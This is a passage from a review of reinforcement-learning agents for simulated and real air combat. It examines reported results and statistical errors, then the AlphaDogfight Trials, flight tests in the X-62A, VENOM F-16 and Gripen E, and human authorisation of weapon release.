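Researchers would need about 700 fights per pairing for a drop from 70% to 65% to be twice its standard error. They would also need several training runs to show that the result isn't peculiar to one team. Simple counts, such as how often both aircraft fire at the same enemy while the other enemy is free to attack, would help explain any difference. Hiding the partner from an agent's observation would show whether the agent uses that information, though a policy may also do worse just because the input is unfamiliar.

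Dantas and colleagues could run a small version of the partner test with what they already have. They could freeze the shared policy, let it fly the leader beside the scripted wingman from the first set-up, and compare the win rate with the original pair's. They could also put the policy trained as a leader in both aircraft. If that pair won as often as the pair trained together, training them together would have added little.

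## Reading the reported results

Few readers can rerun a study's training or test its policies, so they have to judge it from its tables and the accompanying text. Cao's June 2025 report on Light Aircraft Game (LAG) is a good one to practise on because its main results fit in one small table. The table compares the returns of HAPPO and HASAC, the multi-agent versions of PPO and SAC, on five 2v2 tasks at three points in training.

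| Algorithm | Training steps | Unarmed, self-play, hierarchy | Unarmed, self-play | Unarmed, scripted baseline | Missiles, self-play, hierarchy | Missiles, scripted baseline, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAPPO | 510,000 | −54.13 | −13.81 | −109.71 | 385.27 | 13.52 |
| HAPPO | 1,020,000 | −37.56 | −41.23 | −95.81 | 910.50 | 25.07 |
| HAPPO | 1,500,000 | 31.61 | −66.92 | −96.68 | 782.46 | 1,090.17 |
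| HASAC | 130,000 | 30.14 | −24.88 | 31.53 | −6.79 | 4.77 |
| HASAC | 370,000 | 30.25 | −31.12 | 30.68 | 735.59 | 203.80 |
| HASAC | 610,000 | 30.20 | 7.82 | 29.38 | 918.70 | 468.34 |

### Checking the text against the table

Cao writes that HAPPO's returns in unarmed hierarchical self-play "remain negative throughout training", going from −54.13 to −66.92. The table instead shows a late recovery to 31.61, slightly above HASAC's 30.20. The −66.92 is in the next column, for self-play without the hierarchy, so it was probably copied from the wrong cell. Readers can check the disputed value against Cao's plot of HAPPO's evaluation returns for this task.

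The missile results have a similar problem. Cao describes HAPPO's return as rising from 385.27 to 1,090.17, but the first number comes from self-play and the second from fights against the scripted baseline. Cao also reports that HASAC's self-play return rose from −6.79 to 735.59 and places it below HAPPO's peak. But 735.59 is the return at the second checkpoint. At the third, HASAC reached 918.70, higher than HAPPO's best self-play return of 910.50.

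With these corrections, HAPPO leads clearly in only one of the five columns, the missile task against the baseline.

### Two differences besides the algorithm

Cao concludes that HASAC is stronger in simple coordination tasks without weapons and HAPPO in the more dynamic missile tasks. But the tasks also differ in how the agents control the aircraft. Judging by the column labels, both missile tasks used hierarchical control, while two of the three unarmed tasks did not. HAPPO lost clearly to HASAC only in those two unarmed tasks, scoring −66.92 to HASAC's 7.82 and −96.68 to its 29.38. In the tasks with hierarchical control, HAPPO roughly tied with HASAC in the unarmed task, did worse in missile self-play and did better in the missile task against the baseline.

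So the results in the table fit the explanation that HAPPO needs the hierarchy at least as well as the explanation that it is better with missiles. Cao mentions that HAPPO seems sensitive to hierarchical training. Two more experiments would help separate these explanations: an unarmed task against the baseline with the hierarchy, and a missile task without it.

HAPPO also trained longer than HASAC, for 1.5 million steps rather than 610,000. The one task it eventually won was the missile task against the baseline. At 610,000 steps on that task, HAPPO's return was probably about 16, judging by the checkpoints on either side, while HASAC's was 468.34.

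Giving both algorithms equal training steps is fair, but so is giving them equal time on the same machine, since HASAC reuses stored experience and may need more computing per step. Cao reports no training times, so readers can't tell whether equal time was the intention. Greco used a standard evaluation protocol for PPO, SAC and TD3 in simple environments to remove differences of this kind.

Independent evidence supports one of the five columns, Cao's unarmed baseline. Liu and colleagues, who developed HASAC, compared it with HAPPO and MAPPO in an unarmed 2v2 task against LAG's built-in opponents, training each algorithm with at least four random seeds. HASAC learned faster and more steadily, which agrees with the large gap in Cao's column. Even here, the settings may have favoured HASAC, because it adjusted its bonus for random actions during training, while HAPPO had no such bonus and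 a narrow clipping range of 0.05. A better-tuned HAPPO might have closed part of the gap.

### What makes up a return of 1,090

LAG gives 200 points per kill, so shooting down both opponents accounts for 400 or at most 800 of HAPPO's 1,090 points, depending on how the return counts kills. The rest would have to come from the posture reward, the only other positive term that Cao lists.

In the unarmed tasks, where missile kills are impossible, the highest return is 31.61, which shows how much posture was worth there. Adding this to 800 gives about 832, some 258 points short of 1,090.17. The posture reward may have a larger scale in the missile tasks, the fights may last longer, or the code may count kills differently. Cao doesn't break the return down, so readers can't tell which.

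Very different fights can produce the same return if points for posture make up the difference. The table gives three invented examples, counting each kill or loss once.

| Fight | Kills | Own aircraft shot down | Points from kills and losses | Points from position | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clean kills | 2 | 0 | 400 | 690 | 1,090 |
| All four aircraft shot down | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1,090 | 1,090 |
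| No missile hits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,090 | 1,090 |

Low returns are just as ambiguous. HAPPO's return of −96.68 against the unarmed baseline could come from a team that flies safely but needs better tactics because it always has an opponent behind it. If the crash penalty in that task is 200 points, the same return could come from a team that still needs to learn to fly, crashing in about 55% of its fights and scoring 30 points in each of the others.

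*基于时间尺度分离理论的空战深度强化学习分层算法* (谭, 江 and colleagues, 2026), a study of hierarchical learning for air combat, makes the same point in general terms: an agent can obtain a good reward without learning a good policy. Reporting the reward terms separately takes little work. BVR Sim, for instance, has a function that returns each term on its own, so a researcher can plot kills and position as two curves.

### Why self-play returns don't compare

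When a policy fights an equal copy of itself, the points for kills and losses cancel out on average, and crashes can only lower the total. So either nearly all of HASAC's 918.70 points in missile self-play came from position, or its opponent was an older, weaker copy.

HASAC earned a return of 918.70 and HAPPO earned 910.50, each against copies of itself. Because each opponent exists only in its own training run, the gap of 8.2 points doesn't show which team would win if they met. Comparing checkpoints within one run is just as unreliable, because the opponent changes during training. HAPPO's return fell from 910.50 to 782.46 between its last two checkpoints, which could mean that the policy got worse or that its opponent got better.

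A direct comparison would freeze both trained teams and have them fight each other, with each team taking each starting position equally often. Because win rates can form cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, both teams should also fight several common opponents.

### The sampling error of a win rate

Win rates are easier to interpret, but they come from a limited number of fights. In Sun and Tan's test of one policy in several aircraft, the policy trained on the F-16 won 52.81% of 960 fights in that aircraft, or 507 fights. The standard error of a win rate p over n independent fights is

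√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5281 × 0.4719/960) = 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the policy's true rate, which here means about 3.2 points either way. The plausible range is 49.7% to 56.0%.

Halving the margin takes four times as many fights. The table gives the formula's margins for tests of different sizes when the win rate is near 50%.

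| Test fights | Margin, in percentage points | Where this number occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 | Each point on BVR Gym's training curve |
| 64 | ±12 | Each pairing in Chai and colleagues' tournament |
| 960 | ±3.2 | Each result in Sun and Tan's test |
| 9,604 | ±1.0 | – |

The margin of error for a difference between two policies is larger than for a single win rate, because both measurements contain error. It is about 4.5 points when each policy has 960 fights and a win rate near 50%. When flying the F-22, the policy trained only on the F-16 won 80.11% of its fights, and the policy also trained on the F-22 won 77.08%. This difference of 3.0 points is within the 3.7-point margin at these win rates, so it may be due to chance rather than the additional training.

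The formula assumes that the fights are independent. If both policies and the simulator are deterministic, repeating a fight from the same start always gives the same result. A test that repeated 20 different starts 48 times each would contain 960 fights but only 20 independent results, so its real margin of error would be about 22 points.

Sun and Tan also don't separate draws from losses. They report only the win rate, although BVR Sim records whether each fight ended in a draw. The policy did not win 453 of its 960 fights, which could mean that it lost them all and was only slightly better than its opponent, or that it drew them all and was never beaten.

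### Variation between training runs

The 3.2-point margin applies to one trained policy. Training also involves chance, through the network's initial weights, the random actions it tries and the situations it meets. A *random seed* is the number that fixes these choices. Training with another seed would produce a different policy, and more fights with the first policy cannot show how good the second would be.

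This variation can be much larger than the sampling error. On a map from the video game StarCraft II with five units against six, Liu and colleagues report a median win rate of 75.0% for MAPPO, with a standard deviation of 18.2 points, and 90.0% for HASAC, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The spread in air combat could be different, but these figures give an idea of how much variation a single run might not show.

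The table below shows the standard error of the average win rate. It combines the spread between training runs, taken as 18.2 points, with the sampling error of a policy that wins about half its fights.

| Training runs | Fights per run | Total fights | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 960 | 960 | 18.3 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 9,600 | 18.2 |
| 10 | 96 | 960 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 960 | 9,600 | 5.8 |

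Running ten times as many fights with the same policy barely reduces the error. Dividing the original 960 fights among policies from ten training runs reduces it by two thirds, but the nine additional training runs take far longer than additional test fights.

This spread affects comparisons between algorithms most. If one algorithm is truly 10 points better than another, both have this spread, and a researcher trains each once, the worse algorithm will come out ahead about 35% of the time. Even four runs each may be too few. The 15-point gap between HASAC and MAPPO on the StarCraft map is about 1.6 standard errors if each algorithm had four runs.

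Cao doesn't state how many seeds each figure is based on. If there was only one, HAPPO's jump from 25.07 to 1,090.17 against the missile baseline may be due to luck, and Cao's conclusion about missile combat depends heavily on that jump. Sun and Tan, by contrast, decline to rank MAPPO and HAPPO from one run of each.

### What 22 studies release and model

Only six of the 22 studies in Pierron and Lahire's summary table come with code that a doubtful reader could rerun. The table also lists how each study uses radar:

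| Radar in the simulation | Studies | Of these, with open code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 4 |
| Simplified partial observation | 3 | 0 |
| Named radar functions, such as detection or missile guidance | 8 | 2 |

Only two studies have open code and name their radar functions. Both use B-ACE, and the same three researchers wrote them, so outsiders have very little material for checking whether a result depends on radar.

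Only four of the eight studies that model radar list detection as one of its functions. Three of the eight use WUKONG with radar only for warning, lock-on and missile guidance, so the agent always sees its opponent. Radar matters more at long range, yet three of the ten studies that Pierron and Lahire class as beyond visual range do not model radar.

The performance of military radars, like that of missiles, is usually classified. Open code helps readers find programming errors, but it can't show whether the simulated radar resembles a real one.

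#### Equal aircraft and perfect radio links

Pierron and Lahire found that studies often use symmetric fights, with the same type of aircraft on both sides. Symmetry makes a win rate easy to interpret, since two equally good policies should win equally often. But an agent that wins 70% of symmetric fights may do badly when it starts with an enemy behind it or flies the slower aircraft.

When a fight is unequal, a 50% win rate no longer means that the two sides are equally skilled, so a learned policy's win rate has to be compared with that of a reference policy. In BVR Sim, the scripted policy Rule A won 44.31% of its fights in the F-22 and 3.82% in the F-15. A learned policy that won 40% would be worse than the script in the F-22 but much better in the F-15.

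Many studies also assume perfect or nearly perfect communication between teammates. Real links can fail, an enemy can jam them, and pilots sometimes keep radio silence. Kong and colleagues, whose study the survey describes, let teammates communicate only within 6,000 feet (about 1.8 km) of each other. A simple test for a team policy that relies on shared observations is to cut the link partway through a fight and measure how far the win rate drops.

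#### The cost of repeating a run

Bae and colleagues took 18 to 21 days to train each type of agent, according to Pierron and Lahire. Training with five seeds would have taken 90 to 105 days on the same machine, and comparing two algorithms would have taken twice that. Other groups trained on ordinary consumer hardware, and De Marco and colleagues needed much less time for a navigation task without an enemy, so the computation needed depends a lot on the task.

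A 2v2 run in BVR Sim takes about 43 hours of simulation, so five seeds for each of two algorithms would take about 18 days, not counting learning time. A laboratory with several machines could run them in parallel within a week.

The survey's summary table has no column for the number of seeds or the opponents used in testing, so readers have to look these up in each study. In 2024, Gorton and colleagues called for standardisation and more collaboration between research groups. Two years later, Pierron and Lahire still listed standard benchmarks as future work.

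#### Opponents from outside

Contests let researchers test against opponents they did not write. In *知识数据协同的多对手智能空中博弈策略设计*, 冯, 陈 and colleagues (2024) tested a team policy against 12 of the top 16 entries in a Chinese national air-combat contest and reported a win rate above 70%. The entries differed in style and included both hand-written and learned policies, so this was a much broader test than a single script.

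Training also used multiple opponents, so the contest entries count as unfamiliar only if none of them was among those opponents. If the 70% is an average, the policy could still have a serious weakness. For example, a policy that wins 80% of its fights against each of eleven teams and none against a twelfth still averages 73%.

### A short checklist

These questions apply to any study of this kind:

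1. Did the researchers freeze the policy before testing it? If they chose the best of several checkpoints, they should test it again in new fights. The highest of three equally good but noisy checkpoints will on average score about 0.85 standard errors too high.
2. Did the policy face opponents that it had never met in training?
3. How many training runs did each algorithm get, and do the researchers show the result of every run? An average of 60% could mean five runs near 60% or three near 100% and two near zero.
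4. Do they report wins, losses and draws separately? Crashes should have their own count, because an opponent that flies into the ground gives the agent a win it did little to earn.
5. Did the fights start from many different positions, with each side getting the good ones equally often?
6. Did the researchers remove one component at a time and retrain? Liu and colleagues did this with HASAC's rule of updating agents in turn, on nine tasks for simulated robot hands and with all other settings unchanged. The version with the rule scored higher on all nine. Several of the gaps were smaller than the spread between runs, so one task alone would have been weak evidence, but nine results in the same direction are hard to put down to chance.

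## From the simulator to pilots and real aircraft

So far, nearly every opponent has been another program. In August 2020, DARPA had an agent fight a human F-16 pilot in a simulator, and US and Swedish test teams have since let agents fly real fighters. These tests can show whether skill learned in a simulator carries over to a human opponent or a real aircraft, but they show much less about missiles because most of the flights still simulate them or leave them out.

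### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The AlphaDogfight Trials were a rehearsal for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme that planned to move dogfighting agents from simulation to small drones and then to F-16s. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the organisers' account of the contest. Their employer, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, built the arena on JSBSim and wrote the practice opponents. The eight teams ranged from major defence contractors to a four-person firm and had less than a year to develop their agents, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

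The trials covered only one-against-one fights with guns. The runner-up, Lockheed Martin, gives the rules in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. Two F-16s fought for up to 300 seconds, and each agent moved the controls 50 times a second. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet (about 150 to 910 metres) away and inside a cone 2 degrees wide in front of its nose. With the distance d in feet,

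damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

which gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. The cone is about 17 feet across at its near end and 105 feet at its far end, so scoring takes very accurate flying. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it sank below 1,000 feet. A fight that ran out of time was a draw.

Under these rules, an agent only had to point its aircraft's nose at the opponent from the right distance, so it never had to decide whether to fire.

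Each agent always received its opponent's position, velocity, attitude and health, without sensor noise. The human pilot wore a virtual-reality headset, in which an icon pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view and the display flashed red when the opponent was scoring. DeMay and colleagues' laboratory meant these cues to match the information that the agent received. But the pilot still had to look around and read a display, while the agent received updated values at every step.

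### Which agent beat which pilot

The organisers' accounts settle the results of the last day, 20 August 2020.

| Match | Winner | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-final, 20 fights | Lockheed Martin, against PhysicsAI | 13–2 |
| Semi-final, 20 fights | Heron Systems, against Aurora | 17–2 |
| Final, 20 fights | Heron Systems, against Lockheed Martin | 16–4 |
| Human match, 5 fights | Heron Systems, against "Banger" | 5–0 |

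Banger was the call sign of a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. DARPA gives the same 5–0 score for Heron, and Breaking Defense reported it on the day of the contest in *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020).

The confusion probably comes from a second 5–0 result. The Lockheed Martin team reports that its agent also beat a graduate of the same course by that score, in a match open to the top four teams, but doesn't name the pilot. Lockheed Martin published the more detailed technical account, so it is easy to credit its agent with Heron's win in the famous match.

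Five fights against one pilot are a small sample. An agent that wins 55% of such fights would still sweep all five about 5% of the time. The sweep is therefore good evidence that Heron's agent was better than this pilot under these rules, but it gives little indication of how much better. The pilot may also have been adapting. DeMay and colleagues describe quick kills in the earlier fights as the aircraft first passed each other. In the last fight, Banger survived the early passes with aggressive manoeuvres before losing.

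Heron's agent won with accurate head-on attacks, which the scoring favoured. The Lockheed Martin team reports that in most fights of the final, its own agent did not survive the first nose-to-nose exchange, and Heron's aircraft finished with little health left. Lockheed Martin's agent scored 7% more hits, but from further away, where each did less damage. The rules gave Heron a full win however badly damaged its aircraft was, whereas a pilot who has to fly home would also consider the damage. The Lockheed Martin team lost, but the scoring rule supports its argument that its agent suits situations "where self-preservation is paramount".

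DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said the agent had beaten a human "in this limited environment". DeMay and colleagues list perfect information among the environment's unrealistic features.

### The runner-up's policy selector

Lockheed Martin's agent consisted of four policies. Three of them could fly a whole fight, and the team trained each with SAC on a different reward:

- The *control zone* policy tries to stay behind the opponent, where the opponent can do nothing to shake it off.
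- The *aggressive shooter* gets more reward for hits at close range, so it takes the most damaging shots and leaves itself open to a counter-attack.
- The *conservative shooter* gets the same reward for a hit at any distance, so it tries to hold a scoring position even when each hit does little damage.

The team then froze these three and trained a fourth policy, the *policy selector*, to choose among them ten times a second. Its reward came mostly from hitting the opponent and avoiding being hit, with small penalties for pointing away from the opponent and for flying too low.

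The submitted agent flew 100 test fights against each of its two shooter policies flying alone. It beat the conservative shooter 62–26 and the aggressive shooter 65–16, with the other fights drawn. If the selector had always chosen the same policy as its opponent, the two would have been evenly matched, so switching between policies clearly helped. Some of the margin may come from familiarity, since the selector's training opponents included the low-level policies.

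The selector may also have benefited from acting less often than the three specialists. All four policies used a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, but the selector acted ten times a second and the specialists 50 times. A reward ten seconds away therefore kept 37% of its value for the selector but only 0.7% for the specialists, so the selector could learn more from delayed consequences. The published tests don't separate this effect from the benefit of having three specialists.

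The team trained its agent through self-play and against 30 other opponents, then compared 13 versions before choosing one to submit. Over 300 test fights, the first version won 52 more than it lost, while the submitted version won 134 more than it lost.

Two training choices probably hurt the agent in the final. The team had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to give the shooter policies more practice at close quarters, and had left the opponent's health out of the observation. The agent therefore tended to break off inside 800 feet and position itself for the next exchange, even when one more hit would have won the fight, whereas Heron's agent kept attacking.

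The team also had a transfer problem within the simulator. The same network gave slightly different outputs on different graphics processors, by about one part in a million. Over thousands of steps, these differences added up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. To fix this, the team trained with observations cut to six decimal places and actions cut to two. A real F-16 differs from its JSBSim model by far more than a millionth. A policy may still work in the air because it keeps observing and correcting, but a simulated fight cannot predict a real one move by move.

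### Dogfights in the X-62A

ACE flew agents in the X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16 that test pilot students also used for missile evasion. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) names EpiSci, Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works and Shield AI among the industrial partners. EpiSci and Lockheed Martin had competed in 2020.

In the best-known flight, in May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat of an AI-controlled jet. Copp (2024) reports in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that the jet manoeuvred at more than 550 miles an hour as it pursued a crewed aircraft, and that the technology was not fully developed.

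Both aircraft in these dogfights were real, as were the air, the g-forces and the delay between a command and the jet's response, but the shooting was simulated. The agent received the other aircraft's data directly, so it did not have to find its opponent. The X-62A also carries a crew, who could take back control during the students' evasion flights.

DARPA later summarized the flights as proof that an agent could pilot a fighter in a dogfight, but the summary gives no score. To compare an X-62A agent with a simulated one, a reader would need the number of fights, the starting positions, the wins and losses, and how often the crew took over. Takeovers matter as much as losses because an agent that needs rescuing has not flown the fight safely.

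### VENOM and DARPA's AIR programme

The X-62A is one of a kind, but in July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with a kit from the VENOM programme (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model). The kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. The modified aircraft began flying in June to check that the equipment worked, and flights under an agent's control started about a month later, with pilots in the cockpit monitoring the agent (Stassis, 2026).

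DARPA reports no fights or opponents in the July flights, so they provide evidence about the test equipment but not about tactics. They matter because a group of converted F-16s can fly more tests than a single research aircraft, and can fly them in formation.

DARPA plans to use the aircraft in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which focuses on combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights within visual range as routine and long-range combat as the next step. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who was managing AIR at the time, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it. DARPA wants human pilots to eventually command teams of uncrewed aircraft.

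Long-range combat is harder to test in flight than a dogfight with guns because more of each fight has to be simulated. In a gun dogfight, testers can record the positions of both aircraft and calculate fairly directly which one had the other in range. In a long-range fight, the result depends on a missile that may fly for a minute or more, and a program has to calculate that flight unless testers fire a real missile at a real target. Testers can then check the agent's flying with a real aircraft, but they still have to evaluate its shooting with a missile model like those in BVR Gym or BVR Sim.

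### Saab's agents in the Gripen E

The Swedish manufacturer Saab revealed at a briefing on 30 October 2026 that it had tested its own agents aboard the Gripen E fighter for about two years (Aviation International News, *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development*, 2026). Singsit (2026) reports in *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* that an agent controlled the aircraft during combat scenarios beyond visual range. Saab has also tested Centaur, an agent from the defence company Helsing. Centaur first flew in a Gripen E on 28 May 2025 and took part in a series of long-range engagements.

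The Gripen E is a single-seat fighter, so its pilot is best placed to intervene. The aircraft's design also separates mission software from the functions that keep it flying, so a fault in an agent should be less likely to disable the aircraft, though it could still lead to a bad tactical decision.

Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, said that the agents were ready for operational deployment and that the only delay was the customer's ability to absorb them. He was speaking for the company that makes the agents, and whether they are ready depends heavily on the task. Aviation International News lists tasks including assessing an area, denying it to an enemy and assessing battle damage. An agent could be good enough at assessing damage long before it could be trusted to win a 2v2 missile fight. Neither the list of tasks nor the two years of flying provides a success rate for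 damage assessment or 2v2 missile combat.

Saab is also expanding its simulations. With a new computing centre of 1,152 Nvidia processors, it says it can simulate a one-hour flight test a billion times in the period in which its older set-up managed 1,200. That many runs would nearly eliminate the sampling error in a simulated win rate and let Saab train with many random seeds, but they would not correct errors in the simulator, such as a missile that turns too tightly or a radar that detects targets from too far away. More practice flights also give an agent more chances to find and exploit such errors.

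### The missile shot of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, an uncrewed YFQ-44A built by Anduril fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile for long-range air combat, over the Mojave Desert. The date comes from a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *Test phase* (2026). The YFQ-44A is a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), one of a class of uncrewed jets that the Air Force intends to fly alongside crewed fighters.

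A person ordered the attack. Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, quotes Mark Shushnar of Anduril describing the sequence. The aircraft took off, the company's Lattice software received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage the target, and it "fired an AIM-120 as instructed". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* gives a consistent account and states that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator".

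Neither statement attributes any part of the shot to a learned policy. Anduril describes software that received a track and carried out an order, which ordinary programming can do. Some component of Lattice may well use machine learning, but no public evidence shows that an agent like those in this literature chose the moment, the position or the target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* describes a February test in which the aircraft switched from Shield AI's software to Lattice in flight. At that time the Air Force was not considering Lattice for the first batch of these aircraft. Tests of such software start with basic flying and collision avoidance and add harder tasks as confidence grows, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*.

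The target was "digital", so there was no aircraft to hit. The shot could show that the aircraft, the data link and the missile worked together and that the missile left the aircraft safely, but not whether the missile would have caught an aircraft trying to escape. D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*, reads the coloured bands on the missile as those of a live round, so it may have carried a warhead, though that would not change who authorised the shot.

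Other countries had already fired at real targets. Trevithick notes that in December 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma drone launched two missiles, one at a target drone, and an Australian MQ-28 hit a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120. Stassis (2026) reported in *Defense News* on 1 December that the second American type, the YFQ-42A, had since fired an AIM-120 from an internal weapons bay, again at a digital target.

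#### How much an order can cover

The Air Force states that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons". In the same statement, General Dale White says they can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both can be true if a person decides to attack and software performs the steps that follow.

The wider the parameters of a human operator's order, the less the operator decides. An order to immediately engage one particular track leaves the software little choice. An order to engage any hostile aircraft in an area during the next hour would leave the software to decide which aircraft are hostile and when to fire. By Anduril's account, the July shot followed an order of the first kind.

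If an enemy jams the radio link, an operator who must approve every shot can no longer do so, and the aircraft has to hold fire. Commanders who expect jamming therefore have a reason to give broader orders in advance.

The benchmark tasks divide these decisions differently. In BVR Sim, the simulator picks the target and the agent decides when to fire. In BVR Gym's duel, the launch is automatic. Studying the July 2026 arrangement would require a task in which the agent flies into position and proposes a shot that someone else can refuse.

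### What the benchmark tasks leave out

Every aircraft in these simulators is either a friend or an enemy, and the agent usually knows which. BVR Sim's observation table, for example, includes each aircraft's team. A real radar contact doesn't come with a reliable label. It may be an airliner, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, or an enemy that has not yet done anything hostile. An agent trained on correct labels has never had to look for more evidence of an aircraft's identity before firing.

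Adding civilian aircraft to a simulator would be easy, but deciding what they should cost is not. With B-ACE's default payments, a shot with an 80% chance of hitting is worth

3 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 2.2 points

on average, leaving aside the reward for the mission. Now suppose that the contact is a civilian aircraft with probability c, and that firing at one costs L points. Firing raises the expected return whenever

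(1 − c) × 2.2 > c × L

If the designer sets L at 5, the B-ACE penalty for losing the agent's own aircraft, the best policy fires at anything with less than a 31% chance of being civilian. To make the agent hold fire at a 1% risk, L has to be about 218, or 73 times the reward for a hit. By setting L, the designer therefore chooses an acceptable risk to civilians, even if L looks like an ordinary training setting. A limit on the rate of wrongful shots would make that choice explicit, but it would still depend on a good estimate of c, which none of the four open environments requires the agent to make.

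Rules of engagement are a commander's orders about when, where and against whom pilots may use force. They can require visual identification, forbid shots across a border, or forbid firing first, and they can change between missions. The tasks described here give the agent no input for such orders. A programmer could filter the fire command to block forbidden shots, as some studies do with hand-written launch rules. But a policy trained without the filter may keep flying into positions where it isn't allowed to fire, and stay exposed there.

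The rewards also mostly treat restraint as failure. In BVR Gym's duel, an agent that lets the clock run out gets the same −1 as one that is shot down. LAG gives the agent no reward when an opponent turns for home. B-ACE comes closest to rewarding restraint, but holding fire there is only a way to win, and the agent never meets an aircraft it should leave alone.

Researchers could test this part directly by mixing forbidden targets into the fights, freezing the policy and counting wrongful launches. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 encounters, they would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a wrongful launch. Running that many is practical in a simulator but not with real aircraft.

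### How far the flights support the simulations

Agents trained in simulation can fly real fighters. They have flown dogfights in the X-62A and long-range scenarios in the Gripen E. Sun and Tan found that the wrong controller settings could cut a policy's win rate from 80% to zero, and small errors in the flight model or delays in a real jet's controls could have been just as damaging. Several developers have flown such agents, on two types of fighter, so a lucky match between one simulator and one aircraft is an unlikely explanation.

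Winning is a different matter. The table compares the tests by what a combat result would require.

| Test | What controlled the aircraft | Opponent or target | Weapon | Who could step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfights | AI agent | Crewed jet | Simulated | Crew aboard |
| VENOM F-16, July 2026 | AI agent | None reported | None reported | Pilot, with a switch |
| Gripen E trials | AI agent | Long-range combat scenarios | No live shot reported | Pilot aboard |
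| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | Mission software, on an operator's order | Digital target | Real missile | Remote operator |

None of these tests combined a learned policy, a real missile and an opponent trying to survive. The agents that flew against other aircraft did not fire real weapons, and the aircraft that fired had no opponent. Even taken together, the tests don't show that an agent can handle the difficult part of long-range combat. The agent has to judge from uncertain radar data whether its missile will reach an aircraft that will try to escape, while another missile may be approaching the agent.

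Test flights are also gentler than combat. Both crews know a fight is coming, safety rules limit how close and how low the aircraft may fly, and neither side jams radar as it would in war or brings in unexpected reinforcements. These precautions are necessary, and human pilots train under them too, but they remove much of the surprise that a simulator would have to prepare an agent for.

A more informative test would be to freeze a policy, publish its simulated win rate for a set of starting positions, and then fly real aircraft from the same positions. Suppose the simulator predicts that the agent will win 80% of its fights, and it wins 12 out of 20 in the air. If the prediction were right, the agent would win 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time, so the result would cast doubt on the simulator. But if the true win rate were 70%, the same test would miss the difference about three times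 in four. Twenty flights can therefore reveal a large error in the simulator, but they can't confirm a win rate to within a few percentage points.
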